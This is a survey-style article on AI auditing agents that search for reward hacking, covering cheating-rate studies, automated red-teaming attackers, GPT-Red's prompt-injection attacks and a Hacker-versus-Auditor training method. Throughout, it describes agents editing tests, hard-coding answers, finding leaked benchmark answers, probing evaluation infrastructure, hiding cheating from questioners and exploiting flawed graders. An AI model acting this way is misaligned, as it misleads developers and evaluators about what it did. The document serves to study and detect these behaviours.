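# AI auditing agents that search other AI agents for reward exploitation

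## What an auditing agent is and what it looks for

An auditing agent is an AI system that looks for faults in another AI system, in the scoring of that system's work, or in the records the work leaves behind. Most audited systems are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them write and run code, edit files or search the web over many steps. A program or a second model scores what the agent produces. Developers use the scores in training, where reinforcement learning makes behavior that earned a high score more likely. They also use the scores in evaluations, which buyers, researchers and governments rely on to judge what an agent can do. Agents often earn high scores without doing the task, which undermines both uses, and auditing agents look for how they do this.

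### Reward exploitation

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a calendar program. The program ignores leap years, so it fails one of its ten tests, which expects February 2028 to have 29 days. The agent earns its reward if all ten tests pass. It could add the missing leap-year rule, or it could open the test file and change the 29 to 28. Either change would earn the full reward, but the second would leave the error in the program.

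Reward exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score in a way that does not accomplish what the task's designer intended. A specific way of doing this, such as editing the expected number, is an exploit. The ten tests are the verifier, the program that decides whether the agent's work earns the reward. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that researchers at the evaluation organisation METR saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems where agents could easily edit the test files or hard-code the expected answers. Hard-coding in the calendar program would mean adding a line that returns 29 for February 2028 and leaving every other leap year wrong.

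Exploits exist because the score stands in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples: developers use user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing tests as a proxy for working code. The score the agent receives is the proxy reward, R, and what people want is the true reward, R\*. In reward exploitation, optimisation raises R while R\* falls. Joar Skalse and colleagues formalised this in 2022, defining a proxy as hackable if some change of behaviour raises its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. In the calendar case, R goes from zero to one and R\* drops a little, because the developer has lost the one test that exposed the fault.

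Developers use a proxy because usually nobody can measure R\* directly. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) set up a case where they could. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks, left the scoring script inside the folder the agents could edit, and compared the score it reported with a separate reference score. Agents told only to improve the metric tampered with the script in half of the runs. Tampering no longer raised the score once the researchers used a protected copy of the script kept outside the folder. The models were small, and the researchers pooled two types of agent, so the rate of one half may mean that one type always edited the script and the other never did. The experiment is better evidence that agents can exploit a score this way than of how often a strong model would do so.

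A developer can also inflate a score, by training a model on the answers to a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) or by putting the answers in the agent's instructions. The score is just as misleading, but the agent hasn't exploited anything, because it used what its developer gave it. Evidence of the supplied answers appears in the training data or the set-up, and fixing the verifier doesn't solve the problem. When an agent exploits a task itself, it leaves traces in the transcript, the record of its messages, actions and any written reasoning, and a better verifier can often prevent the exploit.

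In a case from March 2026 that Rogero describes, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then went online to find and decode the answers. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. This was exploitation, because the benchmark's designers had encoded the answers to keep them from test-takers. The case is less clear when a careless developer leaves a file of answers in the working folder. An agent that opens the file against its instructions has exploited a flaw, but one told it may use everything in the folder has arguably just done what its developer asked.

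### How often current models cheat

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker launched on 1 December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for further models and reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

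| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order among the best models is unsettled, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to be noise. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary on the way to the goal. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for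 these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other measurements from 2026 give quite different numbers. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. Excluding those passes lowered the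 average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

No single true rate lies behind these numbers, because cheating varies widely with the instructions agents receive and with what they see their teammates do. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it rose for four models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on six frontier models working in teams and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no teammate's work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

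Greater capability has no such consistent effect. AISI found no clear trend, and the studies Rogero collects have conflicting results.

The rate of cheating found also depends on the auditor and how thoroughly they search. Before Kouremetis's study, one audit of the same cybersecurity benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all use the same denominator, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap between the earlier rates and Kouremetis's is large enough that the earlier auditors probably missed a good deal of cheating.

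### Why people hand the search to AI

Asking an agent whether it cheated is the easiest check, but it works poorly. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half of the time. Some of them may have honestly misunderstood the rules, but either way someone other than the agent has to examine the run.

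The reading soon becomes unmanageable for people. Kouremetis had 1,518 runs to audit, one by one, from a benchmark of only 23 tasks. Vaid's experiments involved 20,111 agents, and a reader who gave each of them ten minutes would need more than 3,300 hours. Ten minutes would often be too few. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a collection of research-agent transcripts that Meta assembled to test cheating detectors. The median transcript is over a million characters long, and an average one contains 264 commands, one of which is typically the cheat. AISI still reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and says the extra work slows those results down.

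Exploits vary too much for a simple program to do the reading. A script that checks whether the test file changed would catch the agent that edited the calendar test but miss the one that hard-coded 2028. A hidden test for February 2032 would catch the hard-coding, but neither check helps against an agent that finds a finished solution online. Models in AISI's evaluations searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaks, sometimes trying more than one method in a single run. One model faced a task that was impossible because of a configuration error. It wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

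The forms of cheating also change. When Kouremetis forbade web searches, the cheating shifted towards probing the infrastructure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns, but recognising a new instance of a pattern takes some understanding of what the task was for. A language model can supply a version of that understanding cheaply enough to make reading everything feasible.

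### Four design choices

Auditing agents vary a great deal in construction, and four choices account for most of the differences that matter.

Auditing agents differ in what they examine. Some examine the scoring itself, reading or attacking a verifier to see whether bad work could pass, without testing any particular agent. Others test a live agent, called the target, by placing it in staged situations where cheating would be rewarded, although some targets recognise a staged situation and may behave differently because of it. Others read transcripts after the work is over. An attack on the scoring may find an exploit that no agent would have used, whereas a transcript shows only what one agent did on one occasion.

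Another choice is what the auditor can see. An attacker is an auditing agent that looks for exploits by trying to carry them out or provoke them. Its attack is verifier-aware if it has the verifier's source code and blind if it doesn't. Verifier-aware attacks give a better idea of the worst case, while blind attacks are closer to what an ordinary agent could do unless it finds the code.

An auditor that reads transcripts may see the target's written reasoning or only its actions. Seeing the reasoning helps less than one might hope. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and many of the models whose reasoning it could read cheated without discussing the cheat in it.

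Designers also have to decide what counts as a finding. When the reported and reference scores disagreed, Atinafu and Cohen recorded the run as inconclusive unless they also had evidence of a changed scoring script or access to forbidden data. In a control with an agent that made no changes, the two scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, so counting disagreement alone would have produced false positives. AISI counts any attempt to step outside the task's scope or rules, regardless of the model's intent or whether the attempt succeeded. An attacker can aim for a harder standard, in which the exploit has to run and the verifier has to reward it.

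Someone also has to check the auditing agent's findings. Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors with human review: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a judge, which is a model that reads the transcript and decides whether misbehaviour occurred. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. AISI tested its monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found, and it still treats its rates as lower bounds.

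Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 user complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, and nobody has confirmed that the incidents took place. The collection may be useful for ideas about what to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

### Counting an auditor's mistakes

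Four measures recur in the literature, and a hypothetical example can illustrate them. A judge reads 1,000 transcripts, and in 50 of them the agent exploited the reward. The judge flags 40 of those 50 transcripts and 38 of the other 950, for a total of 78.

Recall is the share of real cases that the auditor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 38 out of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 40 out of 78, or about 51%. An auditor with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong in nearly half of its flags when innocent cases far outnumber real ones.

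Attack success rate is the share of an attacker's attempts that earn the reward through an exploit. If the same team sets an attacker on its verifier and 30 of 200 attempts succeed this way, the rate is 15%. This measures how well the verifier holds up under deliberate attack, not how often ordinary agents cheat. The rate can also seem more reassuring than it should, because if attempts are independent, an attacker with a 15% chance each time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

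Precision depends heavily on how common cheating is, and the cheating rates in Gray Swan's table vary widely. If the invented judge reviewed 1,000 runs from a model that cheats 62.8% of the time, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, about 97% of its flags would be correct. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, only about 14% would be correct. The judge would flag about 46 of the 1,000 runs when only 8 contained a cheat, so counting every flag as a cheat would give a cheating rate of 4.6%. To measure a rate as low as 0.8%, an auditor needs a false-positive rate well under 1%, or a person to check each flag.

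## Attackers trained to make another model fail

One of the earliest auditing agents looked for offensive replies rather than cheating. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. In early work on language models, people wrote the attacks by hand, and Anthropic released 38,961 of these with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the attacks instead, and it produced 500,000 test questions from a one-line instruction.

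In their set-up, the attacker wrote a question that might open a conversation. The target, a chatbot running on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, answered it. A much smaller model, the classifier, then read the exchange and estimated the probability that the answer was offensive. It had learned from conversations in which paid adversaries tried to provoke chatbots.

Without training, the attacker drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 times in total. Perez and colleagues then tried to raise that rate. In one version, they put five earlier questions into the attacker's instructions as examples, favouring those that had drawn the worst replies. In another, they trained the attacker to imitate its successful questions. Both versions drew offensive replies more often, though imitation made the questions less varied. Reinforcement learning raised the rate much further,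 to more than 40% at its most aggressive setting.

At a gentler setting, the attacker's questions were about as difficult and varied as those of the paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers, so the two approaches probably find different faults.

### How an attacker exploits its own reward

The attacker that succeeded 40% of the time had mostly found one trick. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, which were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The reward explains why. If c is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive, the attacker earned

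R = −log(1 − c)

The attacker earned a reward of about 0.7 for a reply that the classifier rated at 0.5, and about 4.6 for one rated at 0.99. The formula did not account for whether the attacker had asked the same thing before. The researchers wanted a broad picture of the chatbot's faults, but the attacker earned a high score without providing one, so the auditing agent was itself exploiting its reward.

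Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and penalized the attacker for drifting too far from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. Weakening the penalty produced more offensive replies but less variety, so the penalty shifted the trade-off between the two without removing it.

An attacker can also earn reward from the classifier's mistakes, because a harmless reply misclassified as offensive scores the same as a truly offensive one. Perez and colleagues advised treating flagged replies as candidates for further checking when the classifier makes many such errors. Training probably makes these errors more common than the classifier's ordinary error rate would suggest, because an attacker trained on the score will drift towards questions that trigger them instead of finding them only by chance, as random sampling does.

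This seems to have happened in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024). The attacker, a small model with 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that made LLaMA2-7b-chat give replies that a classifier judged toxic. LLaMA2-7b-chat's developers had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard test. But the four replies that the researchers chose to show are mostly just confused. In one, the target politely explains that the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, which scored 51%, the target denies that college football is a real activity. One or two of the four are dismissive, but none is abusive. It is hard to say how many of the 196 prompts drew replies that a human reader would call toxic.

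### Paying the attacker for variety

Hong and colleagues focused on the attacker's tendency to repeat itself. Once reinforcement learning finds a few prompts that work, it does little to push the attacker to find others. Making the attacker's choices more random helped only slightly. So they compared each new prompt with everything the attacker had written during training, in both wording and meaning, and gave less reward for prompts that resembled earlier ones, so that a repeated attack earned less reward each time. This produced much more varied prompts than plain reinforcement learning, without making the attacks less successful.

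Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had the attacker make several attempts at each goal in sequence and rewarded each attempt for differing from the earlier ones. For a new attack p, the diversity reward is

D(p) = 1 − max sim(p, q)

where the maximum runs over every earlier attack q in the sequence. To compute the similarity, a model converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for similar texts. An exact copy of an earlier attack earns 0. If the most similar earlier attack has a similarity of 0.3, the new one earns 0.7. Using the maximum, not the average, means that the attacker can't hide a copy among many unrelated attempts. In the fullest version, the researchers first removed the part of the embedding that reflected the topic, so that the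 reward depended on the style of the attack.

They multiplied this by three other terms:

R = S × E × D × L

S measures whether the attack succeeded, E whether it resembles a sample attack for the assigned goal, and L whether it is short enough. E applies only to the first attempt and D only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied, an attacker that does badly on one can't easily make up for it on the others. The length term is there because the attacker had exploited the diversity reward by padding its attacks with arbitrary text to make them look original.

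The table shows five of the approaches that Beutel and colleagues tested against GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attempts per goal. Success means OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, and higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded almost only for success | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
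| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Diversity reward | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Diversity reward for style only | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The style reward produced almost ten times the stylistic variety of plain reinforcement learning but lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. That looks like a good tradeoff, although results varied a lot between runs, especially for the novelty reward.

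The attackers with the diversity reward did worse on a stricter test. Each attempt had a specific goal, such as getting instructions for a particular crime. When the researchers counted only replies that met the goal, these attackers succeeded 3% of the time. The success term in their reward averaged two scores, one for meeting the goal and one from the moderation classifier, and they had largely ignored the goal and earned the moderation score. Much of the added variety was therefore in how they set off the moderation classifier.

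The diversity score is also a proxy. The researchers read the attacks produced with the novelty reward and found them fairly uniform despite their diversity scores. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can look successful by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, and call this an open problem.

### Investigators that start from the behaviour

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker, which they call an investigator, a description of a behaviour and trained it to write a prompt that would produce that behaviour.

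Training data for this is easy to make. The researchers ran ordinary prompts through the target, collected the replies, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. They then rewarded it for prompts that made the wanted reply more likely. When the wanted reply is an exact piece of text, the reward is the probability that the target produces it. Researchers can calculate this directly, so they don't need a judge.

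Removing the judge did not stop the repetition. Some investigators learned to do little except ask the target to repeat the text. That does produce the text, so the success is real, but it reveals almost nothing about the target. Li and colleagues responded by training in rounds. In each new round, a prompt x for a wanted reply y earned

r = log P(y | x) − λ log Q(x | y)

Here P is the target's probability of giving the reply, Q is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written the same prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first investigator would have asked the target to repeat the text, so that request lost most of its value in the second round, and the next investigator learned to lead up to the text indirectly.

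The investigators had a 100% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on part of a standard set of harmful requests, and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. They also induced false statements 85% of the time. When a researcher can describe a behaviour only in words, however, a model has to judge whether the reply fits the description, and the attacker can again exploit that judge.

### Training both sides at once

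The investigators all faced a target that never changed, so a trick that worked once kept working. In self-play, the target trains at the same time as the attacker and learns to resist old tricks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model played both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote a harmful or harmless request, and it won if the defender gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request. The defender earned the opposite reward.

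Self-play made the attacks much more varied. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. When they trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play. The attacker was also supposed to keep each request's original intent, harmful or harmless, but when trained alone, it did so only about 60% of the time by the end of training.

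The defender improved as well. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack that takes several turns of conversation fell less, from 76% to 66%.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely, meaning that the reward model gives each answer a score of at least zero. This is because the defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so it never has to settle for a negative score. The theorem doesn't rule out harmful answers that the reward model mistakes for safe ones, and the researchers accept that real training may not reach the equilibrium.

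To address the risk of a gamed judge, the researchers retrained one defender with a judge from a different developer, and it did better than the original on 8 of 11 measures. The defenders also held up better when judges not used in training scored the attacks, and they improved on nearly all of the benchmarks with predefined labels. This is fairly good evidence that the defenders became more robust, but it doesn't show how many of the attacker's wins during training were real.

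The largest published effort of this kind is GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which is hiding an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys it instead of its user. It drafts an injection, tries it on the defending model, revises it, and submits a final version.

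Programs and judge models check that each attack is valid, and an invalid attack receives no reward. Without these checks, an attacker could cheat by editing parts of the defender's run that a real outsider could not reach.

In early experiments, attackers trained through self-play against a single defender often still settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses, so that the attacker had to probe each one to find out what worked.

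OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026), which accompanied the research, compares the attacker model with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public red-teaming contest. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%. This doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at all red-teaming, because the scenarios were fixed in advance and, as Wallace and colleagues point out, people may think of kinds of attack that it never would.

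OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the same setting fell below 4%. Some of that drop is expected, because GPT-5.6 was trained against that particular attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the contest. This is more independent evidence, although those people could not adapt their attacks to the new model.

Even in this project, attackers found faults in the graders. In one case, the defender was told never to use symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program treated the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker won even though the defender had done nothing its instructions were meant to prevent. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this. The validity checks limited what the attacker could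 submit, but a valid attack could still win through a scoring mistake.

### Asking a model to label its own exploits

These attackers try to make a target model misbehave, so it is a nuisance when they exploit the scoring. But those exploits are useful to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a reward. Reinforcement learning tends to find exploits in a flawed reward without encouragement, but they are hard to notice among thousands of transcripts.

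One proposal is a trial training run in which the model has permission to cheat. The developer tells the model to look for unintended ways of earning the reward, use any it finds, and write "CHEAT" with a short explanation each time. In the calendar example, the agent would announce that it was changing the expected number of days in the test file, and then change it. The developer searches the transcripts for the label, fixes the exploits that turn out to be real, and repeats the run until no new ones appear. The real training then begins, with ordinary instructions.

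The label replaces a difficult reading task with a text search. The model is also asked in advance to admit any cheating. Asking afterwards proved unreliable at AISI, but here the model has permission to cheat and no obvious reason to hide it.

Each labelled exploit still needs checking, because the label only records what the model believes. The model may have misunderstood the task and labelled a legitimate shortcut, or it may have described an exploit that the verifier would not reward. A developer can check the calendar exploit by running the tests on the altered files and then running the program on another leap year. If the tests pass and the program still gives February 28 days, the exploit is real. The proposal includes an optional bonus for real exploits and a small penalty for spurious ones, which makes checking more important because a model could learn to earn the bonus with convincing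 reports of spurious exploits.

Missing labels are harder to deal with. A model can report only what it recognises as cheating. If it has learned to flatter users because flattery earns good ratings, it may do so without ever reasoning about the ratings, so it has nothing to label. Habits learned before the trial run are especially likely to go unlabelled. The method has also had very little testing, and its inventor had tried it in only one environment. It takes few enough resources to be worth trying, but a run without labels is weak evidence that a reward has no exploits.

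### Rediscovering loopholes in social rules

A researcher needs a list of existing exploits to measure how many a search misses. Laws and company rules can supply one, because people have exploited them for years and the authorities have closed many of the gaps. Liu, Mou and colleagues used this history to test what reinforcement learning would find in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026).

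Researchers took 32 sets of real rules, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They gave a language model the old rules, a role to play and a scoring scheme, but didn't tell it to look for loopholes. The model wrote plans, and a second model worked out which actions each plan involved, simulated their effects and calculated a score. The first model received more reward for higher scores. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the next round's instructions, so the model had to look elsewhere.

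The trained model reached 61.25% recall and 90.85% precision. Recall is the share of the removed amendments that matched at least one of the model's plans, averaged over the 32 sets of rules. Precision is the share of the model's plans that matched at least one removed amendment. Suppose legislators had closed ten loopholes in a rule and the model wrote twenty plans. If the plans used six of the loopholes, recall would be 60%. If eighteen of the plans used at least one of the loopholes, precision would be 90%, even if most of the eighteen used the same one.

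Neither figure measures the chance that a plan would work in the real world. A plan that used a real loophole nobody had yet closed would lower precision, because it would match nothing on the list. Liu, Mou and colleagues also report a novelty measure of 12.8%, which is the share of plans that match no amendment after removing near-duplicates. An unmatched plan therefore counts as an error for precision but as a possible discovery for novelty, and someone who knows the law would have to decide which it was.

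A model also matched the plans to the amendments. In a check on 100 pairs, it agreed with the human verdict on 93, though two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83% of the pairs. The researchers warn that the model may give too much credit to broad plans. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments on its list by combining many tricks.

Before reinforcement learning, sampling the same number of plans from the model already gave a recall of 53.75% and a precision of 84.34%. The loopholes in these rules are public, so the model's earlier training data may have described many of them. Rules that the researchers invented are a better test of discovery, and the results on those were mixed. On 20 invented sets of rules in realistic settings, training on those rules gave a recall of 51.95%, against 44.15% for plain sampling. When the researchers moved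 the same rules to fictional worlds, plain sampling had the higher recall, at 60.60% against 52.10%. In both settings, the best model trained on the real rules beat the models trained directly on the invented rules by more than 15 percentage points.

The study is therefore good evidence that a model pursuing a score will use loopholes nobody asked it to find, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the best way to find them. When Liu, Mou and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative. It did better on plans with obvious legal or ethical problems and often missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures. If a model used the same judgement to apply the "CHEAT" label to its own exploits, it would leave most of them unmarked.

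## A hacker and an auditor trained against each other

An attacker rewarded by a classifier tends to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which was a nuisance in several of the red-teaming projects. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) put this tendency to use in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one model, the Hacker, to exploit a reward model, and another, the Auditor, to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. They then trained a model meant for users, using the Auditor to withhold reward from answers that looked like exploits.

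A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. It can also learn unintended patterns from those choices. If people often chose the longer answer, it may give extra reward for length. The study covers three exploits. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, padding means making an answer longer without improving it, and code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests.

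The reward model's parameters stay frozen throughout, so the same text always produces the same activations, the numbers the model computes internally on the way to a score. The Auditor reads these activations.

### How the contest works

The Hacker starts as a copy of the model that the developer will later train for users, so its exploits should resemble the ones that model would find. Its objective has three parts:

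R + λ log A − β KL

R is the reward model's score, which pushes the Hacker towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is genuine. Its logarithm is zero when A is 1 and falls steeply as A approaches zero, so the Hacker has to avoid detection. KL measures how far the Hacker has drifted from its original way of writing, and penalizing it discourages gibberish. Beigi and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and β to 0.1. An answer that the Auditor rates at 0.89 loses about 0.06, while one rated at 0.21 loses about 0.78, which would cancel most of a reward of 0.9.

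The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes as input the 4,096 activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer. Two answers can have the same score but different activations, and the researchers expected the difference to show whether the score came from quality or from an incidental feature such as length. The Auditor's training examples of genuine answers are the ones people preferred in the reward model's training data, and its examples of exploits come from the Hacker.

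Some of the Hacker's answers earn a high reward because they are good, and an Auditor that learned to treat them all as exploits would penalize quality. The latest version of the method picks out suspicious answers with the score

S = (1 − C)G

C measures how closely the answer agrees with the local preference direction, which is roughly the direction in the activations from answers people rejected to answers they preferred. G is the answer's gain in reward. An answer scores high if it gained a lot of reward without moving in the preference direction. If G is 0.8, an answer with C at 0.9 scores 0.08, and one with C at 0.2 scores 0.64.

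This score will miss some exploits. If the people who supplied the preferences liked flattery, then flattery lies along the preference direction, so C is high and S is low. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may need other remedies.

### Keeping the contest stable

If the Auditor becomes too strong, everything the Hacker tries scores badly and the Hacker can't learn which exploits are better, but an Auditor that improves too slowly misses new exploits. The researchers updated the Hacker five times for each update of the Auditor. After the first 200 steps, they updated the Auditor only when its average rating of the Hacker's recent answers rose above 0.5, a sign that the Hacker was fooling it.

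Once the Auditor catches one style of flattery, the Hacker switches to another, and an Auditor trained only on the new style may stop recognizing the old one. The researchers therefore kept up to 1,000 past exploits that had earned a high reward and fooled the Auditor, and mixed them into its later training. They removed stored exploits that the Auditor could easily catch to make room for harder ones.

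The Hacker trains against a slowly updated copy of the Auditor. After each Auditor update, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the Auditor. It would need about 140 of these steps to close half the gap if the Auditor stopped changing. This keeps the Hacker from adapting to quirks in the Auditor that last only a few updates.

Each of these measures helped somewhat. With all of them, the final model gamed 18.4% of coding tasks. The rate rose to 25.0% with a store of only 250 exploits, 25.5% without the 200-step warm-up, and 21.5% when the copy moved twice as fast.

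### Withholding reward from exploits

After the contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a fresh copy of the starting model. The reward for each answer becomes

R · A^γ

where γ sets how severely the Auditor's doubts reduce the reward. Suppose the reward model gives two answers a score of 0.9, and γ is 2. If the Auditor rates one of them at 0.89, its reward is 0.9 × 0.89², or about 0.71. If it rates the other at 0.21, that answer's reward is 0.9 × 0.21², or about 0.04. The exploit has lost nearly all of its value, although the genuine answer has also lost about a fifth. Beigi and colleagues used a γ of 2 for sycophancy and padding and 3 for code gaming.

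This formula works less well as a reward for the Hacker. Good answers get a high reward under it, so the Hacker increasingly writes good answers and finds fewer exploits. When the researchers tried it, the Hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning led to a sycophancy rate of 67.6% and a code-gaming rate of 56.9%. Training with the Auditor brought these down to 36.4% and 18.4%. An earlier version of the study, which used Llama-2-7B, found a similar pattern:

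| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2% | 41.3 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 76.8 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| With a penalty for drift | 58.3% | 68.2 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| With several reward models averaged | 52.8% | 64.6 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| With InfoRM, a reward model trained to ignore irrelevant features | 47.2% | 62.1 | 39.8% | 33.1% |
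| With the Auditor | 38.4% | 77.2 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

The other remedies lowered both sycophancy and helpfulness, but the Auditor lowered sycophancy without making the model less helpful. Average answer length followed the same pattern as sycophancy, rising from 148 to 347 tokens (word fragments) under ordinary training but only to 162 with the Auditor. The Auditor's success was least complete on code gaming, where the final model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

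### Retraining the reward model instead

A simpler way to use the Hacker's exploits is to add them to the reward model's training data as bad answers and retrain it. Beigi and colleagues included this among their baselines for the latest version. They report far less hacking with the Auditor than with the strongest baseline, so the Auditor seems to contribute something beyond the Hacker's data.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had built a whole method, Adv-RM, around retraining. Their attacker has no Auditor to evade. It looks for answers on which two reward models disagree. Once an answer scores above the starting model's average with the reward model under attack, the attacker earns

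R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from that reward model, R₂ is the score from another one, and λ is greater than 1. The attacker does best with answers that one model rates highly and the other rates very poorly.

It found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed that the attacks worked in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. Model judges were less reliable. For the reward model that rewarded gibberish, annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

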